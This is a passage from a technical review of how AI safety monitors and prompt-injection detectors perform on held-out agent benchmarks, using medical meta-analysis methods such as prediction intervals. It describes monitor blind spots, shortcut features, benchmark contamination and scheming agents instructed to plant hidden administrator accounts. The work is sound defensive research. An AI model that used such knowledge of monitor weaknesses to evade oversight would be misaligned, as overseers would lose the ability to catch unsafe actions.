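Eight of the 14 shortcuts on Llama were active about as often on harmless prompts as on attacks, which already makes them suspicious. The other six would be hard to spot without leaving out a dataset, because they were clearly more active on attacks and looked like good detectors. One of these kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin left out the Jayavibhav dataset.

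The evidence does not show that the shortcuts cause the gap, and Fomin does not claim that they do. When Fomin deleted the 14 features, average AUC on the held-out mixed datasets changed by only 0.1 of a point, apparently because other features carried the same information.

In a more informative experiment, Fomin found the 16 directions in the model's activations that best distinguished the datasets and removed them before training the probe. Held-out performance fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Removing the dataset directions should have helped if they carried only information about the source, so some of the information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack. The effects on single datasets were large and went both ways. Detection improved by 21 points on LLMail, a set of email attacks,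 and dropped by 34 points on InjecAgent.

Removing directions was one of seven standard remedies that Fomin tried:

| Remedy | Change in held-out performance (points) |
|---|---|
| Train against a second network that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that distinguish datasets | −1.75 |
| Give small datasets more weight, in inverse proportion to size | −1.0 |
| The same, but in inverse proportion to the square root of size | −0.5 |
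| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance attacks and harmless prompts | 0.0 |
| Delete the shortcut features (tested on Gemma only) | +0.7 |

None of these seven remedies came close to closing the gap of about 8 points. Fomin didn't tune them exhaustively, so better versions may exist. All seven rework the same data, whereas in Akhi's experiment, adding new data of the missing kind changed detection, though the new data had to include harmless examples as well as attacks.

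### How far the result applies to agent traces

Most of Fomin's data are single prompts, but an agent monitor has to judge long runs of tool calls. Jiao and Anderson trained TACIT on whole traces and also saw a drop. Its average macro-F1 fell from 86.2% with all six of their benchmarks in training to 65.7% with each left out in turn.

The gap also appears when Fomin looks only at datasets that contain both attacks and harmless prompts. Across five of these, the accuracy gap averaged 12.5 points. This average leaves out a sixth, BIPIA, which is 95% attacks and would have raised the gap to 41 points. Including datasets with only one class made the overall gap look smaller, because several of the harmless ones were so easy that the probe did well on them whether or not they were held out.

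Two details of the study also favour the held-out results. About a tenth of the data were exact duplicates shared between datasets, all of them harmless, so some of the "unseen" prompts had been in the probe's training data. And Fomin chose which layer to read in each model partly by its held-out accuracy.

A new setting may also bring a kind of attack that no training collection contains. To imitate this, Fomin left whole categories of attack out of training. Accuracy on the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench fell from 71% when only one of the two was held out at a time to 45% when both were. Training on one had evidently improved accuracy on the other.

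All of these tests use fixed prompts, so they don't measure what happens when an attacker studies the monitor and adapts.

### Monitors that did transfer

Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) had much more success with prompted judges in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*. They wanted to detect scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues a harmful goal while appearing to cooperate. Each judge read a trace without the agent's private reasoning and scored it for suspicion from 1 to 10.

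They generated synthetic traces in two ways. In one, a single language model wrote the whole trace. In the other, one model played the agent and another invented the results of its tool calls. They then tried 15 prompts with each of three language models and picked the combination that did best on the synthetic traces.

The test used 7,500 traces of agents running real code in software sandboxes on tasks such as configuring cloud storage. In the unsafe half, the researchers had also secretly instructed the agent to do something harmful, such as adding a hidden administrator account. They removed that instruction from the trace before the judge read it, and used automated checks to confirm that the agent had carried out the harmful action.

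They measured AUC only over false positive rates below 20%, since a monitor with more false alarms would be impractical, and rescaled it so that a perfect monitor scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.1. The judges chosen using the two kinds of synthetic traces scored 0.866 and 0.853. A judge tuned on 1,000 separate sandbox traces scored 0.81, so tuning on the more realistic data gave no advantage. In a smaller experiment with the open model Kimi K2.6, choosing the prompt using synthetic traces raised the score on sandbox traces by 0.19 over an untuned prompt.

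Two differences from Fomin's study may explain Storf and colleagues' better result, although nobody has tested them directly. Each of Storf and colleagues' collections was half safe and half unsafe, and both halves came from the same process, so a monitor couldn't infer the label by recognising the collection. They also chose among only 45 combinations of prompt and model, which limited how closely they could fit the quirks of a dataset, whereas Fomin's main probe had 4,096 adjustable weights.

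The sandbox traces still do not fully match real use. The agents were following a secret instruction and had no harmful goal of their own. The researchers also dropped about 49% of the runs with a harmful task because the agent failed to complete it. A monitor in real use would have to deal with failed attempts too.

### When a held-out test misleads

A buyer who tests a released monitor on a public benchmark may be using data that the monitor was trained on. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared 15 released detectors of prompt injection. PIGuard did best on BIPIA, a benchmark of attacks hidden in emails, tables and code. It caught 95.1% of the attacks at a threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless inputs. Liu then searched PIGuard's published training data for the opening characters of BIPIA's texts and found 1,116 full BIPIA inputs.

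Liu also tested PIGuard on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated email, travel and banking tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. It caught 2.1% of the attacks at the same false positive rate. Part of that difference comes from the format of the inputs rather than the overlap. Still, a 2025 comparison of guardrails had concluded from BIPIA that PIGuard detects such attacks effectively. Only two of the 15 detectors had enough public information about their training data for Liu to search for this kind of overlap.

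A collection that is new to the monitor can still contain the same shortcuts as the training data. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, studied this for models that answer questions by finding the answer in a passage. This task has several known shortcuts, such as choosing words that appear near the question's own words. They ranked ten models, all trained on the SQuAD dataset, by accuracy on each of five outside datasets, then by how much accuracy the models lost on questions where the shortcuts don't work.

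If an outside dataset exposes shortcuts, the two rankings should agree. Kendall's tau, which measures this agreement, is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.81 for the dataset TriviaQA, but only 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for Natural Questions, both lower than the 0.70 for SQuAD's own test questions. Štefánik and colleagues also trained models on the outside datasets, and most of these models relied on the same shortcuts about as much as the SQuAD model, or more.

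The study covers only ten models and a task unrelated to safety, but the same thing could easily happen with agent monitors. If every benchmark places the malicious instruction at the end of a tool result, a monitor that checks only the end will do well on whichever benchmark researchers hold out. Akhi guarded against this by putting both harmless and malicious instructions inside the quoted document and after it. A rule based on position alone classified only 54.4% of those prompts correctly.

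Held-out benchmarks are a particular concern when they share a generator with the training data. The *AgentDoG* paper tests its monitor on ATBench, which was held out of training, but the same synthesis process produced both sets of traces. A monitor that had learned patterns specific to that process could do well on ATBench and worse on traces from elsewhere.

Finally, a test can be too easy to distinguish good monitors from mediocre ones. In *SafeCoEvo*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a safety system that learns while an agent works. It combines a guard model with written safety rules, stored lessons and permissions. The system revises the written part after each task and retrains the guard less often. After it had learned from tasks in two benchmarks, they tested it on cases from AgentDojo, which it had not learned from.

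Without protection, the agent produced unsafe outcomes in 55% of the AgentDojo cases. Six of the seven protected set-ups had no unsafe outcomes, including the full system, a version of it that had learned nothing, and an ordinary guard model on its own. The exception, SafeHarness, had them in 49% of cases. Because the system already had a perfect score before learning anything, this result can't show that the learning transferred, though the paper describes it as strong transfer.

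The set was also small, and appears from the published percentages to have had 53 cases. A set-up with a true unsafe rate of 3% would produce no unsafe results in 53 independent cases about one time in five. Cheng and colleagues tried to make the test harder by choosing cases that a DeepSeek model had failed to solve, but an attack can be easy for a guard to notice even when the task is hard for an agent.

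The other held-out tests were more informative. On 200 security tasks from scenarios not used during learning, learning reduced unsafe outcomes from 20% to 0%. On 100 held-out general safety tasks, unsafe outcomes rose from 17% to 23%, a difference of six tasks that could be chance. The AgentDojo results gave no sign of either change. Including a simple baseline, such as an off-the-shelf guard, makes this problem easy to spot, because a test on which the baseline also scores perfectly is too easy to rank the monitors.

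## How widely accuracy varies between collections

The main accuracy figure reported for a monitor is often an average over several collections. But a company that runs the monitor in one setting gets the accuracy for that setting, which may be far from the average. The company therefore needs to know how much accuracy varies between settings. Medicine has a standard way to estimate this.

### One model in fourteen cohorts

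In *Pitfalls of single-study external validation* (2024), de Winkel, Maas and colleagues tested a model that predicts which patients with bleeding around the brain from a burst aneurysm will die or be left severely disabled. The model uses six facts, including the patient's age, their condition on admission and the size of the aneurysm. The data covered 11,931 patients from 14 studies. The researchers held out each study in turn and fitted the model on the other 13.

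The model's AUC ranged from 0.52, barely better than guessing, to 0.84 across individual cohorts. The average was 0.74, close to the 0.77 from internal validation, so those two figures alone would suggest that the model transfers well.

Some of that spread is due to chance. One cohort had only 60 patients, so its AUC of 0.75 is compatible with anything from 0.59 to 0.91. Chance can't explain the difference between two of the larger cohorts, whose 95% confidence intervals were 0.65 to 0.71 and 0.82 to 0.86. The lower-scoring cohort came from a trial that had excluded 90% of the patients it screened. The remaining patients were much alike, which makes them harder to rank.

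The accuracy of the predicted risks also varied between cohorts. A predicted risk of 50% corresponded to a real risk of about 20% in one cohort and 68% in another. The errors ran in opposite directions and cancelled out, so the predictions were almost exactly right when averaged over the cohorts.

Most published external validations use a single cohort. Researchers who validated this model only in the worst of the 14 cohorts would probably have discarded it, and those who used only the best would have expected too much of it.

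### Internal-external cross-validation

Medical researchers call the procedure in that study internal-external cross-validation. It is internal because the developers already hold all the data, and external because they test each model on a cohort that they did not use to fit it. The steps are the same as in leave-one-dataset-out testing, but the aim is to learn how much the results vary between cohorts as well as how good they are on average.

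In *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023) consider it more informative than a single split, even one by hospital, because one split doesn't show how much performance varies.

The developers also have to decide what data to leave out for testing. They can measure how a method does on a new customer by leaving out one customer at a time. Leaving out one month at a time measures only how it does on existing customers.

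De Winkel and colleagues say the procedure needs many cohorts with enough cases in each, and that it lacks the independence of a test by outsiders because developers usually run it on their own model. They suggest several smaller external validations where pooled data aren't available, each testing a different kind of change.

### Separating real variation from chance

Random-effects meta-analysis combines the results from several settings. It treats the result observed in setting i as a sum of three parts:

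observed result = overall mean + setting effect + sampling error

yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Suppose a monitor catches 80% of unsafe traces in the average setting but only 68% at one company. In a test on 100 unsafe traces from that company, it catches 70. Then the average μ is 80, the setting effect u is −12 and the sampling error e is +2. If the company labelled more traces, e would tend to shrink, but u would stay at −12.

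The variance of the setting effects is called τ² (tau squared), and τ is their standard deviation. To estimate τ², researchers work out how much the results would differ from sampling error alone and count the excess as real variation. They then take a weighted mean, in which each setting has the weight

1 / (τ² + sampling variance in that setting)

When settings differ a lot, τ² dominates this formula. A collection of 2,000 traces then counts for little more than one of 500, because each represents only one setting.

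Two intervals follow from the model, and they answer different questions. In both, m is the estimated mean, SE is its standard error, and t is a multiplier that is about 2 with many settings and larger with few:

confidence interval for the mean = m ± t × SE

prediction interval for a new setting = m ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

The confidence interval shows how precisely researchers know the average result, μ. As they add settings, the standard error (SE) approaches zero, and so does the interval's width. The prediction interval shows where the result in one new setting is likely to fall. It never becomes much narrower than μ ± 2τ, because true results vary between settings with standard deviation τ.

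Accuracy can vary widely between collections. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) pooled results from 364 general practices for QRISK2, a British model of heart disease and stroke risk. The average AUC was 0.83, with a confidence interval of 0.826 to 0.833. The prediction interval for a new practice was 0.76 to 0.88, about 17 times as wide.

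The other example is a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg, which researchers tested in 12 studies. On average, the number of clots it predicted was within 2% of the number that occurred. But the prediction interval for a new population ran from 38% to 272% of the true number. For the brain-haemorrhage model, a rough calculation that counts the 14 cohorts equally gives an AUC prediction interval of 0.55 to 0.87, compared with a confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.78.

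Papers often report I² instead of a prediction interval. I² is the share of the variation between results that is real rather than sampling error. It was 92% for the AUC of the brain-haemorrhage model. Riley and colleagues warn that I² can mislead when samples are large. Suppose the setting effects and the sampling error each have a standard deviation of 2 points, so I² is 50%. If researchers test 25 times as many cases in each setting, the sampling error falls to 0.4 points and I² rises to 96%, even though the settings differ no more than before. The prediction interval is in the same units as the result, so a buyer can use it directly.

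### TACIT on six benchmarks

The same approach works for agent monitors. Jiao and Anderson tested their probe, TACIT, on six benchmarks of labelled traces. Four have come up already: R-Judge, ATBench, TraceSafe and AgentDojo. The other two are ASSEBench, a collection of safety and security cases, and OpenAgentSafety, which contains traces of five agents working in real tool environments.

The table gives macro-F1 in per cent for the best version of TACIT, which combines activations from many layers of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The last column is for AgentDoG-4B, which Jiao and Anderson ran as released.

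| Benchmark | Traces | Unsafe | TACIT, benchmark in training | TACIT, benchmark held out | AgentDoG-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 571 | 53% | 97.0 | 89.4 | 91.7 |
| ASSEBench | 2,293 | 53% | 89.8 | 84.3 | 79.4 |
| ATBench | 1,000 | 50% | 94.5 | 58.7 | 61.3 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 1,298 | 41% | 72.7 | 57.3 | 49.3 |
| AgentDojo | 2,075 | 18% | 76.9 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
| TraceSafe | 2,250 | 48% | 86.5 | 48.3 | 43.3 |
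| **Mean** | | | **86.2** | **65.7** | **61.1** |

The two TACIT columns cover slightly different traces. For the first, Jiao and Anderson trained on about 80% of every benchmark and tested on the remaining 1,900 traces. For the second, they trained on five benchmarks and tested on every trace in the sixth. The released guards were the same in both tests, so any change in their scores comes from the choice of test traces. AgentDoG-4B averaged 62.3 on the smaller test portions and 61.1 on all traces, and the averages of the two other guards changed by 0.4 and 2.4 points. These changes are too small to explain the 20.5-point drop in TACIT's average. Individual rows are noisier, with a guard's score changing by as much as 11 points.

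The drop in accuracy varied widely around the average. TACIT lost 5.5 points on ASSEBench and 38.2 on TraceSafe. The scores in the first column were a poor predictor of these losses. ATBench had the second-highest score, but TACIT lost 35.8 points there. Shortcuts like those Fomin found in prompt collections may explain some of the loss.

The two small drops may be small because the training data still contained traces similar or identical to the held-out ones. According to *ATBench*, traces in R-Judge and in the larger part of ASSEBench average about five turns and 470 tokens (word fragments), while its own average nine turns and almost 4,000 tokens. When Jiao and Anderson held out R-Judge, the training data still included a benchmark of similar short traces. Some traces also appear in more than one benchmark. In the main test, Jiao and Anderson kept all copies of a trace together in either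 the training or the test data, but they mention no such step for the held-out test.

Part of the variation comes from the metric. Macro-F1 depends on the share of traces that are unsafe, so a monitor that never flagged anything would score 45 on AgentDojo but only about 32 on R-Judge and 33 on ATBench. AgentDoG-4B scores 41.5 on AgentDojo, which is below that baseline. TACIT's scores on AgentDojo (56.2) and ATBench (58.7) are similar, but it beats the baseline by only about 11 points on AgentDojo, compared with about 26 on ATBench.

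### AgentDoG on reported and unreported benchmarks

The *AgentDoG* paper reports results for only the first three benchmarks in the table. In Jiao and Anderson's test, AgentDoG-4B averages 77.5 on those three and 44.7 on the other three.

The developers didn't necessarily pick flattering benchmarks, since TraceSafe came out about three months after their paper, and Jiao and Anderson produced the AgentDojo traces themselves. The second group of benchmarks also seems harder in general. TACIT, with each benchmark held out in turn, averages 77.5 on the first three as well, but 53.9 on the others. Its gap is 24 points and AgentDoG's is 33, so most of AgentDoG's gap could come from the benchmarks rather than from anything specific to AgentDoG.

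One of the three reported benchmarks is ATBench, whose traces come from the same generator as AgentDoG's training traces but use different tools. In the AgentDoG paper, AgentDoG-4B was 92.8% accurate on an early version with 500 traces. The revised version has twice as many traces, which are more than twice as long on average, and adds risks that appear early in a trace but take effect several turns later. *ATBench* reports 64.0% accuracy for the same guard on this revised version, which Jiao and Anderson also used.

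The published precision and sensitivity imply that the false positive rate rose from about 10% to about 61%, while sensitivity fell only from 96% to 89%. A company that planned for one false alarm in every ten safe traces would have got about six. The traces shared an origin with the training data, but this did little to preserve accuracy once they became longer and more complicated.

Revising the benchmark also changed which monitor was more accurate. GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in December 2025, was 90.0% accurate as a prompted judge on the early version, slightly behind AgentDoG-4B. On the revised version it was 69.0% accurate, five points ahead of AgentDoG-4B. Its early score was probably too high, because GPT-5.2 was one of four models whose votes helped set the labels, and people checked only a fifth of the cases where all four agreed.

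AgentDoG-4B's own paper reports accuracies of 91.8%, 80.4% and 92.8%, an average of 88%. With only three results, the multiplier t is 4.3, and the prediction interval runs from about 27% to 99%. Macro-F1 isn't the same as accuracy, but an interval that wide would have prepared a buyer better than the average for the later macro-F1 scores in the 40s.

### A prediction interval for the next benchmark

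TACIT's six held-out scores are 89.4, 48.3, 58.7, 84.3, 57.3 and 56.2. Their mean is 65.7 and their standard deviation is 16.9.

Sampling error accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the six scores. Their variance is 284, while the margins of error Jiao and Anderson give for each score imply an average sampling variance of about 1.6. The observed standard deviation is therefore a good estimate of τ.

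Applied directly to the scores, the formula gives a prediction interval of 19 to 112, but macro-F1 can't exceed 100. The usual remedy is to work on the logit scale, which has no upper or lower limit, and convert back at the end:

1. Convert each score p, written as a fraction, to ln(p / (1 − p)). For example, 0.894 becomes 2.13 and 0.483 becomes −0.07.
2. Find the mean and standard deviation of the six converted scores, which are 0.77 and 0.90.
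3. Look up t for six results, which is 2.57.
4. Compute 0.77 ± 2.57 × 0.90 × √(1 + 1/6). The 1 under the root stands for the new setting's own effect, and the 1/6 for uncertainty about the mean. The result is about −1.7 to 3.3.
5. Convert back. The 95% prediction interval is about 15 to 96.

Some statisticians use a slightly larger t when they estimate τ, which gives an interval of 13 to 97. Taken at face value, the calculation also implies that TACIT has a nearly one-in-four chance of scoring below 50 on a new benchmark.

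Jiao and Anderson report a much narrower interval, 65.7 ± 1.0. They obtained it by repeatedly resampling the traces within each benchmark, always with the same six benchmarks. It is correct, but it answers a different question, as a comparison shows:

| Interval | Range | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled traces, same six benchmarks | 64.7 to 66.7 | TACIT's average on these six benchmarks |
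| Confidence interval for the mean | 46 to 85 | TACIT's average over all benchmarks of this kind |
| Prediction interval | 15 to 96 | TACIT's score on one new benchmark |

If Jiao and Anderson labelled ten times as many traces from the same sources, the first interval would shrink to about a third of its width, but the other two would hardly change.

The result doesn't depend on using Qwen3-4B. A version of TACIT that reads Llama-3.1-8B's activations had a held-out mean of 63.5 and almost the same standard deviation, 16.7.

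A buyer needs a guard with a high mean as well as a small spread. Qwen3Guard varied least of the guards compared, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points, but its mean was only 40.8 because it flagged so little on every benchmark that its scores stayed close to those of a monitor that flags nothing.

### What the interval can't show

The six benchmarks aren't a random sample of the settings where someone might use TACIT, though the calculation treats them as one. Researchers built them to test safety, and Jiao and Anderson chose them from the labelled collections that existed. None of the six consists of ordinary traffic from a company's agent. *ATBench* cautions that its synthetic traces don't have the same distribution as traces from deployed agents.

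It isn't clear which way this biases the result. Benchmark designers often look for difficult cases, so a company's traffic could be easier to judge than any of the six benchmarks. It could also be harder, since the company's tools, users and definition of "unsafe" may match none of them. The interval of 15 to 96 describes a hypothetical seventh benchmark, built and chosen in much the same way as the first six, so it is not a 95% guarantee for the next customer.

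The method also assumes that the setting effects follow a bell curve on the logit scale. TACIT's scores look more like two groups, with two in the 80s, four between 48 and 59, and none in the middle of the interval, where a bell curve would put many results. With only six scores, this could be chance, or TACIT may do well on short traces of one kind and poorly on everything else. In the second case, knowing which group its own traces resemble would be more useful to a buyer than the interval.

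For these reasons, the exact endpoints deserve little weight. The size of the variation is much better established, because it is visible in the raw scores without statistical modelling. A company that knew only the average of 65.7 could easily be off by 15 or 20 points.

### How many settings it takes

More settings would help, but only up to a point. If the mean and standard deviation stayed as they are, the prediction interval would narrow like this:

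| Number of settings | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2 to 99 |
| 6 | 15 to 96 |
| 10 | 20 to 95 |
| 20 | 24 to 94 |
| Unlimited | 27 to 93 |

Twenty settings bring the interval close to its limit and give a much better estimate of the spread. If the setting effects follow a bell curve, six results with a standard deviation of 17 points are compatible with a true standard deviation of about 11 to 41 points. With 20 results, that range narrows to about 13 to 25. So about 20 settings is a reasonable target, and an interval based on fewer than ten is useful mostly as a warning.

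Even if a monitor were tested in unlimited settings, the interval would be 27 to 93, which is too wide to plan with. A useful interval requires accuracy to vary less between settings. Suppose a monitor averages 80 over 20 settings and a buyer wants its accuracy to fall between about 70 and 87 in 95% of new settings. The standard deviation between settings would have to be about 4 points, a quarter of TACIT's.

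A better monitor might achieve that. A vendor can also restrict its claim to a narrower range of settings, for instance by pooling results only from companies that use its monitor on coding agents. Those settings probably differ less from one another, and the interval would apply to the next coding deployment but not to an agent that books travel.

Researchers can also try to explain the variation by looking for features of a setting that go with good or bad results. Six benchmarks are too few to identify which features matter. For example, trace length separates TACIT's two high scores from some of the low ones, but many other features might too.

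The settings also have to be independent of each other. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) reports accuracies of 92.2%, 72.4%, 80.0% and 84.0% for its 4B model on four benchmarks. Three of these belong to the ATBench family, which shares its risk categories with the model's training data. For two of those three, the developers also trained the model on traces in the benchmark's format before testing it. A prediction interval that counted the four benchmarks as independent settings would be too optimistic for a company whose traces are unrelated to ATBench.

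## Transfer to new tools, agents and trace formats

The trace that a monitor reads depends on the tools, the agent and the logging software. Changing any of these changes the monitor's input, even if the work, users and rules stay the same.

### The same case, measured differently

Medical statisticians call this kind of problem predictor measurement heterogeneity. It occurs when, for example, two hospitals measure the same predictor in different ways. Suppose a model computes the log-odds L = −4 + 0.02 × (blood test result). A patient with a result of 150 has L = −1 and a predicted risk of 27%. A second hospital's assay reads 30% higher, so the same blood gives a result of 195 and a predicted risk of 48%, although the patient is no sicker. If this is the only difference, the model still ranks the second hospital's patients correctly, and a new threshold fixes the problem. If the assay is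 also noisier, some sick patients get low results and the model ranks patients less accurately, which changing the threshold can't correct.

A new trace format may push all of a monitor's scores up or down. It may also leave out information the monitor needs, such as tool outputs, or present that information in a form the monitor can't interpret.

Researchers can isolate the effect of format by presenting the same case in several formats. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 public examples of safe and unsafe prompts and replies and had a language model turn each into a longer conversation, an agent trace and a multi-agent trace. They then trained the smallest Qwen3Guard model to give every version of a case the same label and a similar internal representation. Its F1 rose by 57 points on ATBench, whose log format was not in the training data, and its average F1 on ordinary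 prompts and replies changed by less than half a point.

Much of the gain on ATBench could come from flagging more traces, because Qwen3Guard models flag very few agent traces and a monitor that flagged every trace in ATBench would have an F1 of 66. The calibration result is more convincing, because flagging more traces would not produce it by itself. Pham and colleagues grouped verdicts by the guard's confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. The new guard's gap was 35 points smaller than the original's, averaged over ATBench and two benchmarks with custom rules. Every public guard they tested had a gap of more than 30 points on at least one of the three benchmarks. A guard with a gap that size might be 95% confident and right only 65% of the time. If a company sent only the low-confidence verdicts to a person, it would miss many of that guard's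 errors.

A company can use the same idea without training anything. It can convert a few hundred labelled traces into its own log format, run the monitor on both versions and count how many verdicts change. Because the cases are the same, any change must come from the format or from randomness in the monitor.

### New tools

Each tool comes with a schema, which gives its name, what it does and what inputs it takes. A monitor has to read the schema to tell whether a call makes sense. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceSafe*, tested this ability. They started with traces in which agents had completed multi-step tasks correctly. For each unsafe trace, a program inserted one flaw and cut the trace off at the flawed step. There are 12 kinds of flaw in four groups:

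| Group | Kinds of flaw |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Malicious instruction in a tool's description; malicious instruction in a tool's output |
| Privacy leak | Personal details, an access key or internal data passed to a tool that has no use for them |
| Hallucination | Call to a tool that doesn't exist; invented input value; unrequested extra input; missing unit or format; missing data type |
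| Inconsistent interface | Outdated version of a tool alongside the current one; description that contradicts the tool's name or inputs |

Chen and colleagues compared 13 general-purpose language models, prompted as judges, with 7 specialised guards. When the monitors could answer only "safe" or "unsafe", the guards tended to miss unsafe traces, while the general-purpose models tended to flag safe ones. Llama Guard 3 flagged about 14% of the unsafe traces and 2% of the safe ones. Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model, flagged 92% of the unsafe traces and 90% of the safe ones, even when given written definitions of the risks. No monitor's average accuracy across the two kinds of trace exceeded about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

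Llama Guard's average also combines very different detection rates for different flaws. It caught every trace with leaked personal details and 35% of those with a leaked access key, but at most 6% of traces with any other flaw. It would therefore be of little use to a company whose tools never handle personal details.

The answer options mattered as much as the choice of model. In another test, the judges chose between "benign" and the four groups of flaws. Qwen3-14B's false positive rate fell from 90% to 16%, and it still named the right group for 83% of the unsafe traces. Judging by the percentages, the test included only 80 to 90 safe traces, but the fall is far too large to be chance. All four Qwen3 models improved by at least 25 points overall, while several other models did worse. Operators can't assume that a prompt that worked with one model will work with another.

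Chen and colleagues also found that models' TraceSafe scores had a correlation of about 0.8 with their scores on a test of finding errors in text written from structured data, 0.63 with a coding test and 0.05 with resistance to jailbreaks. They conclude that the main obstacle is reading structured data such as JSON, the format of most tool calls, and that safety training matters less.

That conclusion applies more to TraceSafe than to agent safety in general. Seven of the 12 flaws are defects in a tool's schema or mismatches between a call and the schema, so skill with structured data naturally raises a model's score. The sample is also small. With only 13 models, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.6. The correlation with structured data is more certain, with a range of about 0.45 to 0.94. A buyer with complicated tools therefore has good reason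 to test a monitor on those tools' schemas, whatever its score on chat benchmarks.

New tools can also cause false alarms. *Parallax* (Fokou, 2026) describes a gate that checks an agent's proposed actions with written rules, a small classifier and, for some actions, a prompted language model. The classifier had been trained to recognise prompt injection in text, but in the gate it had to judge actions. In a test of 50 legitimate actions from everyday software work, the gate blocked 18. The classifier caused 14 of these blocks, on actions that wrote or deleted files, sent email or made web requests. It labelled all 14 as injections with a confidence of 1.00. Raising the classifier's threshold would not fix this problem, because these harmless actions already have the highest possible score.

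To solve this, Fokou sent seven types of action directly to the language model, skipping the classifier. The gate then blocked none of the 50 legitimate actions and stopped 277 of the 280 attacks, down from all 280.

Both figures are probably optimistic. Fokou added rules after testing exposed gaps, so the 280 attacks don't appear to be a held-out test. The language model made the other four wrongful blocks, on commands that took the same route through the gate in both configurations. Fokou attributes these blocks to random variation between runs, so another run of the improved configuration might also block a few legitimate commands.

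Written rules need no training data, but they don't necessarily transfer better. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) reports that a set of rules for checking agents' actions missed 52.9% of the unsafe actions in an outside collection, even though no attacker had adapted to the rules.

### Information that guards have but don't use

A guard can represent the information it needs internally and still give the wrong verdict. Jiao and Anderson returned to the 180 pairs that three guards' outputs had ranked no better than chance. The pairs come from TraceSafe and differ only in the called tool's schema. This time the researchers looked for the distinction in the guards' activations:

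1. Run both traces in each pair through the model and record the activations h at the last token, separately for each layer.
2. Using four fifths of the pairs, average the differences h(unsafe) − h(safe) and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction v.
3. In each remaining pair, score both traces with v · h, which measures how far a trace lies along that direction, and check whether the unsafe one scores higher.
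4. Repeat with a different fifth held back until every pair has had its turn.

At the best layer, the unsafe trace scored higher in up to 94% of pairs for the guards and 98% for the general-purpose models they were built from. The signal was strongest in the middle layers and weaker towards the final layer, where a guard produces its label.

Jiao and Anderson tested whether the direction simply detects an incomplete schema anywhere in the trace by making the same edit to a tool that the agent never called. In Qwen3-4B, these control traces scored above the safe ones only 54% of the time, close to chance, while the unsafe traces scored above the controls 96% of the time. The activations therefore reflected whether the incomplete schema belonged to a tool the agent called.

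The researchers found a second direction, for harmful content, using pairs that differ in what the agent writes. Its cosine similarity to the direction for unsafe tool use was close to 0 in most layers, where 1 means two directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. When they split the pairs for a single risk in half and compared the two resulting directions, the similarity reached 0.81 in one model and 0.87 in another, so the near-zero result was not just noise. Each direction also ranked the other risk's pairs less accurately than its own. A monitor trained on harmful content may therefore learn little about unsafe tool use.

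In a further check on ATBench, using a direction for one risk to rank cases of the other gave AUCs of 0.30 to 0.37. These scores overstate how separate the two risks are, because they fall below 0.5 partly as a result of the method. The check first removed the direction that separates all unsafe traces from safe ones, and removing what two directions have in common tends to make the remainders point in opposite ways.

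The 98% result shows that the information is present, but a probe trained on other data may not detect it. Jiao and Anderson tested their direction on pairs with the same kinds of edits as the pairs they used to find it. When they held out each benchmark in turn, the version of TACIT that reads Qwen3-4B's activations scored lowest on TraceSafe.

*The Agent Knew* (2026) gives a more extreme example. Its probe was trained on a benchmark called CAPE-Bench and uses the acting agent's own activations to track the agent's belief that an action is authorised. On AgentDojo, with a threshold that flagged 10% of harmless actions, the probe flagged 7% of attacker-induced tool calls in one agent and 9% in another, less than the 10% that flagging actions at random would have caught.

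The agents' written reasoning suggests why. They treated the attackers' text as an instruction from the user, and one of them, gpt-oss, mentioned a reason for doubt before only 2% of these calls. The probe was built to catch an agent that knows it is exceeding its authority, but these agents had been fooled. A probe on a separate model doesn't depend directly on the agent's beliefs, although the same text could fool that model too.

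### From whole traces to single actions

Many benchmarks ask whether a finished trace is unsafe, but a gate has to decide whether the next action is. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, tested monitors on both tasks. Their results include AgentDoG, the general-purpose model on which it is based, and their own guard, StepGuard:

| Monitor | F1, whole traces | F1, single actions | Accuracy, single actions |
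|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no safety training | 63.3 | 69.2 | 79.3% |
| AgentDoG-4B | 77.8 | 61.1 | 52.5% |
| StepGuard | 83.3 | 84.1 | 84.8% |

AgentDoG's training raised F1 by 14.5 points on whole traces but lowered it by 8.1 points on single actions. A company that used whole-trace scores to choose a monitor for blocking single actions would have picked AgentDoG over the untrained model and got worse blocking decisions.

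The problem was false alarms. In a separate breakdown, AgentDoG flagged 73.5% of safe cases, as well as 98.8% of unsafe ones. This may be because it was trained on finished traces, where a malicious instruction in a tool's output is a useful warning sign. When a guard is used as a gate, the same instruction stays in the history of every later action, including the harmless ones, so a guard that reacts to the history will block them all.

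Zheng and colleagues designed StepGuard's training data to prevent this. They generated a trace up to a risky decision, then wrote three continuations from the same point. In one the agent takes the unsafe action, in another it refuses, and in the third it notices the risk and finds a safe way to continue. Because the three share the same history, the guard can only tell them apart by what the agent does next. They also added harmless traces that use the same tools, so the guard wouldn't learn to treat the use of a tool as a sign of danger.

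Adding labels for unfinished traces raised average accuracy on whole traces from 80.4% to 83.8%, and adding the harmless traces raised F1 on one of the single-action benchmarks from 69.2 to 75.2. The second result fits Akhi's finding that a classifier needs harmless examples of any new feature that appears in attacks.

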